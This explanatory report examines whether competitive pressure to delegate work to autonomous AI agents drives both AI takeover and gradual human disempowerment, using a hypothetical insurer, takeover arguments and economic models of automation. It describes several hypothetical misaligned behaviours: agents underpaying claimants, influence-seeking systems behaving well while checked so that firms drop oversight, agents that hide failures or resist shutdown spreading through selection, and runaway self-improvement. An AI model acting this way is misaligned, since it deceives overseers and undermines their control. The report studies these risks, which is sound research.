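# Commercial pressure to delegate to autonomous AI, and whether it links AI takeover to gradual human disempowerment

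## The claim and the terms it uses

Commercial pressure to delegate to autonomous AI is the incentive for an organisation to hand work to AI systems because it could save money, work faster and gain market share, and because it can expect to lose out if its rivals do so first. Governments face similar pressure from tight budgets and military competition. Writers on AI risk connect this pressure with two dangers. In an AI takeover, AI systems deliberately gain control over people against their will. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step because these no longer depend on human participation, which can happen whether or not any AI system seeks power.

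AI takeover and gradual human disempowerment both begin when someone decides that an AI system should do what a person used to do. Whether that makes them "two faces of the same trend" depends on what the phrase means, and people who use it can mean quite different things.

### Delegation and agents

In this report, delegation means giving an AI system the authority to carry out work or make decisions without a person approving each step. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when people hand tasks to agents, uses nearly the same definition. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), delegation done well also requires that responsibility and accountability move with authority, and that both parties know their roles and limits. Much real delegation will not meet these requirements, because a firm can hand over authority quickly and leave unsettled for years who answers for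 an agent's mistakes. This report uses the looser definition because it includes careless handovers, which matter most for both AI takeover and gradual disempowerment.

An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and accounts, with little or no human approval along the way. A chatbot that answers a question and waits for the next one is not an agent. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent may pass tasks on to other agents. A manager who approves the first handover may therefore not know about later ones.

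### An insurer with 200 claims handlers

A hypothetical insurer employs 200 claims handlers, who read accident reports, look at photographs of the damage, check the policy, decide how much to pay and send the money. The insurer buys AI agents and introduces them in stages.

At first the agents only propose a figure for each claim, and a handler approves or changes it. Strictly speaking this is not yet delegation, though a handler who clears a claim every few seconds isn't really reviewing them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in everyday use of AI assistants, predicts a similar stage, in which people compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. Those teams can win on efficiency even if their output has drifted away from human values.

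Next, the insurer lets the agents decide claims, and the handlers see only appeals and unusual cases. Finally, the agents get credentials for the payment system and pay claims without anyone checking. The managers have decent reasons at every stage. Claims settle in minutes, the wage bill falls, and a competitor has just announced the same thing. According to *Gradual disempowerment*, an introductory article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, early adopters experience success rather than any loss of power, and this encourages competitors to follow.

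Letting the agents pay gives them money and system access. They can move funds, read customers' medical and bank details, and write to garages and builders in the insurer's name. This matters if the agents are misaligned, because they would need this kind of access to act against the people who deployed them.

The handlers lose their jobs, along with expertise and bargaining power that don't appear in the insurer's accounts. After a few years, nobody at the company can tell a fair settlement from a poor one without asking the agents. A walkout by 200 handlers would once have stopped all claims, but a walkout by the few who remain changes very little. None of this depends on misalignment, because the handlers would be no better off if the agents followed the insurer's instructions perfectly.

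Both dangers require similar decisions to accumulate across the economy. If one insurer delegates its claims to an AI agent, its handlers can find other work as long as other employers need people, and an agent that can pay for car repairs is very far from controlling a country. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how many small choices, each of which saves time or money, add up until switching the systems off costs too much and people have lost the skills to take over again. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) likewise treats humanity's loss of control as building up from local delegations, and stresses that many of these are rational for whoever makes them.

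### Misalignment and takeover

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways it can arise. A developer may train a system on a goal that only approximates the real one, or the system may draw the wrong lesson from sound training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. A claims agent could go wrong in either way. For example, if its training rewarded low payouts and few complaints, it might learn, without anyone asking for it, to underpay the customers least likely to complain.

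An AI claims agent that underpays claimants is misaligned, but this is far from a takeover. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a critical examination of the arguments for takeover, notes that some degree of misalignment would be unsurprising, but the takeover argument needs something much stronger. It needs, for instance, agents that give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or agents that value some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs that harm. Ordinary misbehaviour by deployed agents is therefore only weak evidence of a takeover danger, unless there is also reason to think that it grows into the stronger kind.

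Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for the severe cases: the system has the capability to undermine human control, it has a propensity to use that capability, and people have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. The opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the agent can reach, and which actions it has permission to take, such as running code or starting financial transactions. Delegation affects this last condition. When the insurer lets its agents pay claims as well as decide them, it adds a permission but leaves their capabilities and propensities roughly unchanged.

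This limits how much of the takeover danger commercial pressure to delegate could explain, since capability and propensity come mostly from how developers build and train the systems. But the limit is not exact, because Bengio and colleagues also expect deployers to face pressure to spend less on safeguards, and weaker safeguards make any given propensity more dangerous.

### Disempowerment, and who ends up with the power

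The term gradual disempowerment comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which Kulveit and colleagues argue from six claims about why institutions serve people and how they might stop. They call the extreme case absolute disempowerment. In culture, that would mean ideas and artefacts changing faster than people can follow, until people can no longer understand them or take any meaningful part in them.

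What happened to the insurer's handlers is far from human disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegation alone does not establish disempowerment, because people may keep real decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The danger lies in losing the ability to reverse the delegation. If the insurer could rehire and retrain its handlers within a year, or a regulator could order it to, then the handlers have lost their income, which is bad enough, but people in general have not lost control.

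Policy documents often call both dangers "loss of control". The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguished active from passive loss of control. Active loss of control means AI systems working to undermine human control, which is close to takeover. Passive loss of control means people delegating important decisions to systems too fast, complex or opaque for meaningful oversight (people's ability to notice what a system does, stop it and undo its effects). Passive loss of control overlaps with gradual disempowerment but is not the same, because the insurer's directors might oversee their agents very well while the handlers lose their livelihoods and bargaining power.

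In that case the handlers' lost power has gone to other people, and the outcome is power concentration, in which a small group gains control while most others lose it. Its most extreme form is Hendrycks and colleagues' scenario of a state that uses AI to win a strategic monopoly and then dictates terms to everyone else. Whether power has passed to shareholders or away from people altogether matters a great deal for the question of what links takeover to disempowerment, though it may make little difference to a handler. Figures on shrinking payrolls cannot show which of the two is happening.

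### Three readings of "two faces of the same trend"

- **Common cause.** One incentive raises both risks. Pressure leads to delegation, and delegation both gives agents access and strips people of influence.
- **Feeding.** Each risk makes the other likelier.
- **Same process.** There is only one event, and people describe it twice.

If AI takeover and gradual disempowerment share only a cause, building agents that reliably do what their users intend would remove most of the takeover risk but leave disempowerment untouched. If they are the same process, building such agents would deal with both.

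Researchers can test the common-cause reading in ordinary firms. It predicts that organisations under stronger competition delegate more, and that where they delegate more, agents hold wider permissions while people hold less knowledge and less bargaining power. Both effects have to appear in the same places, but either could easily occur without the other. An insurer might replace all 200 handlers with agents that can only propose a figure to a fixed program with a strict payment cap. People would lose influence, but the agents would gain almost no access. A software company might give agents free access to its servers while hiring more engineers than before. If most delegation looked like one of these two cases, or if firms delegated about as much without competitors as with them, the common-cause reading would be hard to defend.

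The claim could also fail, less obviously, if the two risks come from different incentives. The takeover danger may depend mostly on a handful of AI developers racing to automate their own research, and disempowerment on millions of employers trying to save on wages. These motives are similar, but a policy aimed at one could have no effect on the other.

The feeding reading can be tested by comparing cases with the same amount of delegation. For example, two insurers might use identical agents with identical permissions, but one has kept fifty experienced claims handlers and the other has kept none. If the first insurer notices and reverses strange payments sooner, then losing human skill makes misaligned agents more dangerous, and disempowerment feeds takeover risk. If monitoring software catches just as much without the handlers, this link is weak.

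Replying to a comment on *Gradual Disempowerment*, someone who appears to have co-written the paper said that a good part of the reason for studying disempowerment was the belief that it increases takeover risk, but conceded that the paper does not develop the connection much. The reverse claim, that takeover risk increases disempowerment, is harder to support. A misaligned agent that advises managers might steer them towards delegating more, which an experiment could test. But visible misbehaviour might equally frighten firms into withdrawing agents' permissions, in which case takeover risk would slow disempowerment.

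One clear case of either danger without the other would refute the same-process reading. For example, obedient agents might leave people without influence, or a takeover might begin inside an AI company before most of the economy had delegated anything important. Supporting the reading would require evidence that people lose influence only where agents have pursued their own goals, and that misaligned agents gain power only through people's decisions to delegate to them.

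*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to Kulveit and colleagues on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, argues that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misalignment or end in power concentration. Only the versions that rely on misalignment support the view that gradual disempowerment and AI takeover are the same process, because in the others a few people end up in charge, not AI. 80,000 Hours holds that disempowerment could happen even if nobody builds a power-seeking AI, but admits that the two possibilities are difficult to disentangle.

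Loose definitions can settle, without evidence, whether AI takeover and gradual disempowerment are the same process. Bengio and colleagues count a conflict with the intentions of society as a whole as one form of misalignment. Under that definition, an economy of perfectly obedient agents that stopped serving people would be misaligned, and the two processes would automatically count as the same. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, defines takeover to include human disempowerment. That is reasonable as a description of how a takeover ends, but it leaves open whether the gradual and sudden routes to that outcome are the same. Limiting misalignment to conflict with what developers or users intend, and distinguishing how disempowerment happens from the outcome itself, makes it possible to use evidence to address the question.

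### What evidence can reach

Nobody has observed an AI takeover or a completed gradual disempowerment, so no study measures either one directly. The available evidence concerns individual steps, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn that support for one step does not automatically extend to the whole pathway. Arguments can show that a step is possible and reveal its hidden assumptions. Economic models can show whether self-interested firms would delegate more than is good for them as a group, but only under the modeller's assumptions about costs and demand. Experiments can isolate what an agent does when told to make money, or what a supervisor fails to catch, but in settings simpler than a real firm. Usage data record the authority people have handed over, which is far less than the permanent, structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Surveys record what people expect and intend. Company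 cases show how the pressure operates in real organisations, but the dramatic ones attract the most attention. Law and insurance can show that the pressure is resistible, in cases where a rule or the cost of liability stops a firm from delegating.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) grades the evidence on AI takeover. It scores 19 studies on eight properties that a dangerous system would need, based on whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its result would hold outside the laboratory. The overall verdict is "weakly plausible", which describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. Strategic deception had the broadest support. The two available studies of autonomous replication, an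 AI system's ability to copy itself and keep the copies running, pointed in opposite directions.

No study scored high on whether its results would carry over to real deployment, and Uuk and colleagues doubt that responsible research on the most dangerous properties could ever score high. The systems they assessed date from mid-2025 or earlier, so their verdict is somewhat out of date. They also set aside the passive and delegated routes to loss of control, which are closest to what happens to the insurer's 200 handlers.

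## Arguments that one incentive drives both risks

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways AI could go badly wrong, one slow and one sudden. Both start with companies and governments using machine learning for more and more of their important work.

The slow failure comes from a gap between what people want and what they can measure. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as reducing reported crime, but badly for what those measures stand for, such as preventing crime. Machine learning would widen the gap. Companies would still make profits, but increasingly by manipulating customers and capturing their regulators. Investors who tried to do something useful with their dividends would be surrounded by advisers who only made them feel that they had had an effect. For a while people could notice the damage and correct the measures,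 but eventually that work would become so complicated that they had to automate it too. A state that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

The sudden failure requires AI systems that seek influence for their own purposes. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and an influence-seeking system would score well because doing its job is a good way to gain influence. It would look harmless for as long as that served its purposes. Good behaviour would stop serving them once society depended so heavily on automation that it could not recover from many systems failing together. Christiano expected the failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack.

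In Christiano's post, the dependence on automation that builds up during the slow failure makes the sudden one impossible to undo. Clarke, in a short summary of the post, describes a single wide deployment of AI agents that then goes badly in one of two ways, or more likely in some combination. But Christiano says little about why firms deploy these systems, and influence-seeking comes out of training, whatever the motive for deployment. His two failures share a dependence on automation, and later writers added the claim that commercial pressure produces it.

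Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, draws a seemingly similar distinction between decisive and accumulative risk. Decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In accumulative risk, many smaller harms weaken institutions until some trigger causes an irreparable collapse. These categories don't match takeover and gradual disempowerment well. Christiano's sudden failure, though a form of takeover, is largely accumulative, since it depends on years of growing fragility followed by a shock. Gradual disempowerment needs no trigger or collapse. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, the economy grows and people may even get richer while their say in it shrinks. Kasirzadeh's smaller harms also include disinformation and cyberattacks, which often come from people misusing AI rather than from organisations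 delegating to it. The speed of a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence about its cause, and anyone who claims that both risks share an incentive has to argue for it separately.

### The argument, premise by premise

Assembled from these works and later ones, the argument that commercial pressure drives both dangers looks like this:

1. Organisations save money and time by delegating to AI agents, and lose business if their rivals do so first, so they delegate more and more.
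2. Delegation gives the agents money, system access and authority.
3. Some of these agents are misaligned badly enough to use what they have to take control from people.
4. Delegation also costs people the wages, skills and bargaining power that their influence depends on.
5. By the time the damage is obvious, people can no longer afford to take the work back, or the agents can stop them.

Both arguments rely on delegation growing and being hard to reverse. Only the takeover argument depends on agents being misaligned and having access, and only the disempowerment argument depends on the claim about wages and skills.

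*Gradual Disempowerment* gives four reasons to expect delegation to keep growing. The first is competitive pressure, because a firm that insists on close human oversight will be slower and more expensive than one that doesn't. Scalability asymmetries are differences in how fast a workforce can grow. The insurer needs years to train a good claims handler, but it can run another copy of an agent for the price of the computing power. Governance gaps are differences in regulation. Employing a person brings minimum wages, safety standards, social contributions and income tax, while running an agent brings few equivalents. Anticipatory disinvestment means that people and firms stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. School-leavers stop training as claims handlers and the insurer closes its training scheme, perhaps years before any agent can do the job properly. The insurer then has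 to buy agents because there is nobody to hire.

Companies would have reasons to delegate to AI even without competitors. An insurer with a monopoly would still like cheap labour that it can copy and that the state barely taxes. Because companies have several incentives, they are more likely to keep delegating, but this also makes "one incentive" an imprecise description. Some of what Kulveit and colleagues fear has little to do with employers. They expect people to turn to AI companions because human patience and affection are scarce, and that would weaken human culture.

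The strength of the pressure matters more than its existence. An insurer whose unsupervised agents pay out on fraudulent claims also loses money, and it will keep its checks as long as the fraud costs more than the checkers. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this balance to shift over time. Once AI-run operations set the pace of business, a firm needs more AI to keep up, and every human check causes a longer delay relative to the work around it. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about costs, which differ greatly between industries.

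Delegation gives agents access almost by definition, but how much depends on how firms loosen control. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, imagines a firm that checks an agent's work carefully at first, then drops the checks to save time after months without a correction. The firm also moves from detailed briefs to general goals, and an agent with a general goal may need a bank account, authority over other agents and the power to hire and fire. A clean record is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because an influence-seeking system of the kind Christiano describes would behave well while people were checking and earn the same record as a reliable one. Competition thus rewards firms for trusting a clean record, even though it is the evidence that such a system could most easily fake.

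Whether any agent would use its access to take control is a separate matter, and the incentive settles less of it than one might expect. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues from six premises about the years up to 2070:

- Developers become able to build, at an affordable price, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works.
- There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
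- It is much harder to build such systems so that they would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
- Some deployed systems do seek power, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
- Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone.
- This amounts to an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

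In Carlsmith's argument, the incentive is to build capable planning systems, and nobody has to want power-seeking ones. The danger is that a misaligned system looks just as good to buyers and is much easier to make. Each of his six premises assumes the ones before it, so his overall estimate (about 5% in 2021, raised to more than 10% a year later) is in effect a product of six probabilities. Even if the incentive were certain, the other five probabilities would still lower the estimate.

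In the boldest version of the shared-incentive argument, Hendrycks claims that competition both makes people hand control to AI agents and shapes those agents. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. AI agents would meet these conditions, because firms customise them, build new ones from old ones and copy whichever do best. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it, so it will sometimes earn more. An agent that is harder to switch off will also tend to last longer.

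Hendrycks bases this on the Price equation, a general formula for how selection changes a population. Let z be how much an agent cuts corners and w the number of copies that firms make of it. From one generation to the next, the average of z changes by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

where w̄ is the average number of copies, and Δz is the difference between an agent and its copies, which is zero if the copies are exact. As a made-up example, suppose that half of all claims agents cut corners, and that insurers make three copies of each corner-cutter for every two copies of a scrupulous agent. The covariance is 0.25 and the average number of copies is 2.5, so the share of corner-cutters rises by 0.1, from 50% to 60%. After ten rounds it is about 98%.

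If customers sue or a regulator imposes fines, so that insurers make two copies of each corner-cutter and three of each scrupulous agent, selection removes the corner-cutters just as quickly. The result depends on whether corner-cutting covaries positively or negatively with the number of copies, which competition alone doesn't determine, and on buyers, courts and how easily anyone can detect corner-cutting. Hendrycks answers this reasonably well by arguing that people select for what looks useful. An agent that hides its failures would spread as if it had none.

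Another difficulty is Hendrycks's broad definition of "selfish", which covers behaviour that helps an AI spread at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends it. An agent that takes a claims handler's job will often meet this definition, so a single process of selection produces both takeover and gradual disempowerment almost automatically. But taking someone's job, cutting corners and even resisting shutdown all fall short of planning to take control.

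The premise that people lose influence by delegating to AI comes mostly from *Gradual Disempowerment*, which makes six claims about how this happens. Economies, states and cultures broadly serve people now, though nothing guarantees this. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they need human labour and thought. If they need less of either, both kinds of influence weaken. Where they already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively. Problems in one spread to the others, as when companies use their wealth to change regulation. If enough of them drift away from human interests together, people end up unable to command resources or affect what happens.

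Kulveit and colleagues point out that labour has received around 60% of US output for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up around 70% of that output. These figures show how much the economy has depended on people, but they aren't evidence of how people would fare in an economy that didn't need them. Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has ever seen such an economy.

Delegation also has to become hard to reverse. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined 100 billion AI "employees" and gave two reasons why people could not go back. They would have no other way to get the work done, and the system could stop them if they tried. Obedient agents present only the first obstacle, which is weaker because a country could still decide to spend twenty years retraining people, however painful that would be. The country may not have that choice if the agents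 resist.

Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that slow change might also give people time to understand the problem and respond. Christiano was less hopeful because he thought there might never be a moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong, and that a society good at fixing small failures might never have a medium-sized one to serve as a warning.

### Does disempowerment need misaligned AI?

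Davidson argues that even if firms delegate nearly everything and hardly anyone earns a wage, people as a whole don't necessarily lose power. People still own the firms, and whatever the firms' AI agents earn belongs to those owners. If AI systems receive no wages, all income comes from capital and goes to people. If they do receive wages, anyone can buy more computing power and run more of them, which may push their pay down to roughly what it costs to run them. If that fails, governments can tax AI wages at more than half and give people the proceeds. The result is a few very rich people and a great many with no economic power, which concentrates power rather than disempowering everyone.

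Davidson is similarly unconvinced about culture and the state. AI systems may produce most of what people watch and read, but people with money still decide what sells. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies, and it is hard to see why they would compete so fiercely that they lost their own positions, especially if truthful AI advisers could warn them. In notes labelled "very rough", Davidson guesses that everyone being disempowered in a world where developers have solved alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

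Handing decisions over to AI might also be good. People are often selfish and incompetent, and if an aligned AI would decide better, refusing to let it could be a grave mistake. The insurer's customers, for example, might well get fairer settlements from AI agents than from tired claims handlers with a long queue.

Davidson finds one version of gradual disempowerment coherent. In it, AI systems are misaligned but don't seek power, and competition forces people to use them even if they spend over 99% of the value they produce on their own goals and return only the rest to their owners. This intermediate state may not last. With millions of AI systems working on alignment research, they might be aligned well enough to solve the problem, or so misaligned that they sabotage the research, which would be an ordinary takeover scenario.

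Kulveit replied in a comment under the post that the dispute depends on what "aligned" means. If an aligned AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well, disempowerment can happen without misalignment or power concentration. If an aligned AI does what humanity would want after full reflection, Davidson is right, but people don't usually mean anything that demanding by the word.

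The difference matters because Kulveit expects an institution's AI systems to serve the institution, and thinks the person nominally in charge of a state or large company often serves it too. Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the king's name, but he now has little say in what it collects or how the government spends it. Owners of capital could end up in the same position, with income in their name and no control over it. A government's AI systems could instead serve one president, but that would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship, and Kulveit expects the state and its citizens to fight it.

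Davidson asked why the people in office wouldn't see this coming and change the systems' goals, and why a system that really served the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal aims, such as protecting its people. Another commenter objected to the example of English kings, arguing that their loss of power looks more like takeover than gradual disempowerment, since Charles I was executed after defying Parliament and James II was deposed.

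The underlying disagreement is about what an organisation gives up by keeping people in charge. Two people discussing Kulveit and colleagues' paper online explored this by imagining two rivals, one reckless and one cautious. The reckless one tells its AI to gain as much power as possible. The cautious one gives the same order but adds that its people must stay in charge. One participant predicted that the reckless side would win and that its own people would end up powerless too. The other replied that an aligned AI could compete just as hard for the cautious side while still deferring to its people about how to use the power it gained, so caution would be almost no disadvantage.

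If alignment were still unsolved, caution would slow a company down. The second participant assumed that the winner takes everything and that the cautious company starts anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, with every position equally likely. The company then spends one month on alignment work, which has a 50% chance of success. To win, it needs a head start of more than a month, which it has in a third of cases. The alignment work succeeds in half of those, so the company wins with an aligned AI one time in six, compared with one in two if alignment were already solved and caution caused no delay.

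The company suffers this heavy loss only once, whereas gradual disempowerment requires the cautious to keep losing until they have nothing left. Alignment research may well be a one-off expense, but human oversight in an ordinary firm is a recurring one, since the insurer pays its checkers every month. If firms could confirm once that their agents were trustworthy and then stop checking, the second participant would have the stronger argument. But if they have to keep checking, commercial pressure works against human control for as long as they do.

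If misalignment means conflict with what developers or users intend, an AI system that loyally serves an institution isn't misaligned, and Kulveit's scenario is coherent. It remains unclear why the owners would lose influence as well as the handlers. This matters less for the claim about a shared incentive, because even on Davidson's view, commercial pressure could both give misaligned agents access and deprive most people of their influence. That influence would pass to shareholders and officials, so humans would still hold it.

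One *Gradual Disempowerment* author compared disempowerment's effect on takeover risk to the effect of races between AI developers. One possible mechanism came up in the discussion of Davidson's post. Even a badly misaligned ruler has to keep most people alive while the economy depends on them, as terrible governments generally have. Once the economy can run without people, the same degree of misalignment could do far more harm. If people lost their economic importance, a takeover might therefore be deadlier, even if it were no more likely.

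### A takeover that starts inside a laboratory

A takeover might not need wide commercial delegation. Christiano conceded part of this in 2019. Both of the failures he described assume that AI has already spread fairly widely, which becomes less likely the faster capabilities improve. With very fast progress, he expected the same basic problems to arise within an AI laboratory instead of across the world.

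Hendrycks and colleagues describe a separate route to losing control, which they call intelligence recursion, where AI systems carry out AI research by themselves and each generation designs the next. In their example, a developer has one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed and copies it 10,000 times. Even if research only became ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year, and people might no longer be able to follow it. They consider loss of control the default outcome if anyone runs this process at full speed with existing safeguards.

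In that case the misaligned systems would get their access from the developer's own computers and code. No insurer would have to open its payment system to them, and most people could still have their jobs, skills and votes the day before the takeover. The motive would also be partly different from an insurer's wish to cut its wage bill. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that states will start a recursion to gain a monopoly on power, and that officials will accept a double-digit chance of losing control to avoid falling behind.

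Hendrycks, writing alone in 2023, doubted the laboratory scenario, which tends to assume an almost overnight jump in capability. He thought it more reasonable to expect many useful agents to spread gradually and improve as they did so. A laboratory that lets agents do research without approving each step is also delegating, and it may well do so because a competitor could reach that capability first. Delegation under competition could therefore be necessary for takeover even in the laboratory scenario. But only a handful of developers would be delegating, and nobody else need lose a job or a say in decisions as a result.

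How much of the takeover risk comes from ordinary organisations' decisions to delegate depends heavily on how quickly AI advances from capable agents to agents that could take control. If insurers, banks and ministries use capable agents for ten years before that point, their decisions will determine much of what a misaligned system can reach. If the interval is a few months, most of these organisations will not have deployed agents yet.

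## Economic models of firms that compete by automating

If ordinary organisations do have years to deploy capable agents, commercial pressure does harm only if some of them delegate more than is best for everyone. Three recent economic models give different reasons why firms might do this: the workers they lay off are each other's customers, they can't afford to check what their agents do, and they can't afford to keep human reviewers attentive.

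### Laying off each other's customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry of N identical firms. Each firm employs one worker per task at a wage w. AI can do a task for c, so replacing a worker saves s = w − c. Firms automate the easiest tasks first. Once a firm has automated a share α of its tasks, the next one costs kα to integrate, where k measures how fast the difficulty rises.

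Workers are also customers. They spend a share λ of their income on what the industry sells, while owners spend nothing there. A laid-off worker recovers a share η of the lost wage through a new job or benefits. Each layoff therefore costs the industry this much in sales:

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

All firms sell at the same price and divide the industry's revenue equally. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving s but loses only ℓ/N in sales, because its rivals lose the rest. It keeps automating until the next task costs as much to integrate as the firm gains from it, which happens when kα = s − ℓ/N. Each firm therefore automates

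α = (s − ℓ/N) / k

If the firms could decide together, they would count the whole loss of sales and automate only

α = (s − ℓ) / k

The difference between the two is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k. In an example with ten firms, w = 1, c = 0.3, λ = 0.5, η = 0.3 and k = 1, so s = 0.7 and ℓ = 0.35. Each firm automates 66.5% of its tasks, but the firms would automate only 35% if they chose together. The table shows one firm's gain compared with a world where no firm automates, as a share of its original wage bill, calculated with Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's profit formula.

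| | The other nine automate 35% | The other nine automate 66.5% |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm automates 35%** | +6.1% | −3.8% |
| **This firm automates 66.5%** | +11.1% | +1.2% |

The firm earns more by automating 66.5%, whatever the other nine do. Foreseeing the problem doesn't help, because a firm that holds back alone ends up worse off than if nobody had automated. All ten therefore gain 1.2% when they could have gained 6.1%, and workers' income falls by almost half instead of about a quarter.

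A monopolist with these costs would still automate 35% because AI is cheaper. That is just over half of the automation in the example, and competition accounts for the other 31.5 percentage points. The model also predicts that industries with many small firms will automate more than concentrated ones, which researchers could check. Falling profits during mass layoffs would be a more distinctive sign, since cost-cutting technology normally raises profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that layoffs have not reached the necessary scale or speed, and they present their result as a vulnerability in the economy rather than a crisis already under way.

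Better AI makes the trap worse in this model. If an AI system also produces more than the worker it replaces, each firm hopes to take customers from its rivals by automating further, but because all of them do it, no firm's market share changes.

The example also shows how much the model simplifies. If workers spend half their income on the industry's products, the "industry" must be as broad as consumer goods, which has far more than ten firms. Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, criticises an essay that describes a similar spiral of layoffs and falling demand. He argues that prices would naturally slow such a spiral, and that spending on data centres is itself a large source of demand. Prices do fall in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, but output is fixed in its basic version, so lower prices can't increase sales. They concede that their monetary measure understates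 what consumers gain when goods get cheaper.

Falling wages or owners spending more of their profits in the industry would narrow the gap between how much firms automate and how much they would choose to automate if they decided together, but neither would normally close it. The result is most sensitive to η, the share of lost wages that workers recover. If they recover everything, the gap disappears, and if they move into better-paid jobs, firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think η is below 1 because workers displaced in the past lost a large share of their earnings for a long time. That is reasonable evidence about factory closures, but weaker evidence about an economy that is also rapidly building data centres and power stations.

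### Why only an automation tax closes the gap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test six policies. Here is what each would do in the ten-firm example:

| Policy | Share of tasks that firms automate |
|---|---|
| Retraining that raises η from 0.3 to 0.6 | 68%, when 50% would now be best for the firms together |
| A universal basic income | 66.5% |
| A tax on capital income | 66.5% |
| Giving workers all the profits | 63.6% |
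| An agreement among five of the ten firms | 52.5% in those five, 66.5% in the others |
| A tax of 0.315 on each automated task | 35% |

A policy changes how much firms automate only if it changes what they gain or lose by automating one more task. A basic income adds the same amount to a firm's sales however many workers the firm replaces. A tax on capital income takes the same proportion of every possible profit, so it doesn't change which choice is most profitable. Retraining and profit-sharing do affect the decision because they restore some of the spending lost when workers are replaced, but part of the loss usually still falls on rivals. An agreement to limit automation would work if every firm joined and kept to it, but each firm would earn more by breaking it, and outsiders can't easily see how much a firm has automated.

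The automation tax charges a firm ℓ(1 − 1/N) per task for the sales its rivals lose, or 31.5% of a wage in the example. A government would have to measure each firm's automation, perhaps from payrolls and purchasing records, and firms might move the work abroad. If AI also raised output, the tax would have to be higher.

In *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*, Scott, who campaigns for basic income, disputes Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's conclusion that it would not prevent layoffs. They warn against applying that conclusion to every basic income design, since they modelled an equal payment to everyone out of general revenue. Basic income could also matter a great deal for disempowerment even if it prevented no layoffs, because people with money can still influence what the economy produces.

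The automation tax, on the other hand, would stop firms from hurting each other but leave much of the disempowerment in place, because workers' loss of influence is a separate problem. The tax brings firms back to the level of automation that is best for their owners, and at that level workers in the example still lose about a quarter of their income. A government that gave workers' income even half as much weight as profits would allow no automation in this example.

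### When checking costs more than a firm will pay

AI systems in *The AI Layoff Trap* do exactly what firms want, so the model has nothing to say about misaligned agents. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, study agents whose work might be wrong in ways that nobody notices. They compare what it costs to have an agent do a task with what it costs a person to verify the result:

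cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the truth comes out / expert's experience

Doubling computing power halves the cost of automating a task. Nothing comparable lowers the cost of verification, which depends on human time and on experience that takes years to build. More experienced experts verify faster but also charge more, and if wages rise faster than experience, hiring better experts makes verification more expensive.

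A firm automates a task when an agent is cheaper than a worker, and has a person check the result when the check fits its budget. An insurer might do both for a broken windscreen claim, since a handler can compare a photograph with the garage's bill in a minute. Checking might be too expensive for a serious back injury claim, where it could take years to find out whether the settlement was fair, even though an agent could draft that settlement for a few cents. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Runaway Risk Zone", where automation is cheap and verification is unaffordable, but firms deploy the agents anyway because they keep the savings while much of the harm falls on others. As computing gets cheaper, more tasks enter the zone.

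The formula for verification is questionable because it makes the cost rise in proportion to the wait for the truth, although an insurer needn't pay a claims handler for the whole five years an injury takes to heal. Catalini and colleagues reply that somebody carries the risk of an undetected error for all that time. This is true, but the cost of carrying that risk depends on how likely and how large the error is, and the formula includes neither. They also reclassify any check that becomes measurable, such as an automatic test of a computer program, as ordinary work that agents can do, so the checking left for people is hard to automate partly by definition. Whether the zone grows depends on how much of today's checking can be turned into automatic tests, which the model doesn't determine.

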